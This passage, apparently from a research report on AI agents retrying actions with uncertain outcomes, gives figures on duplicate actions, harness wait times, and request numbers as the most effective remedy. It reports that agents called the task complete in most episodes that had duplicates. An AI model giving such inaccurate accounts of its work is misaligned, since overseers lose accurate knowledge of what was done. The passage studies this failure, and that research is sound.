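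A limit on the delay would have helped here, but a complete transcript would not, because the missing information was never in the agent's state. When the harness waited 120 seconds before checking, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once rose from 39 to 99 percent. When the delay could be anything from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave only 84 percent.

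The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of episodes with a duplicate. Many of these reports would have been accurate if the first request had failed, which was consistent with everything the agent had seen. The most effective remedy was for every service to accept a request number and ignore repeats of it, so the agent did not need to find out whether the first request had succeeded. This reduced the share of episodes with duplicates from 28 to 4 percent, and most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a number.
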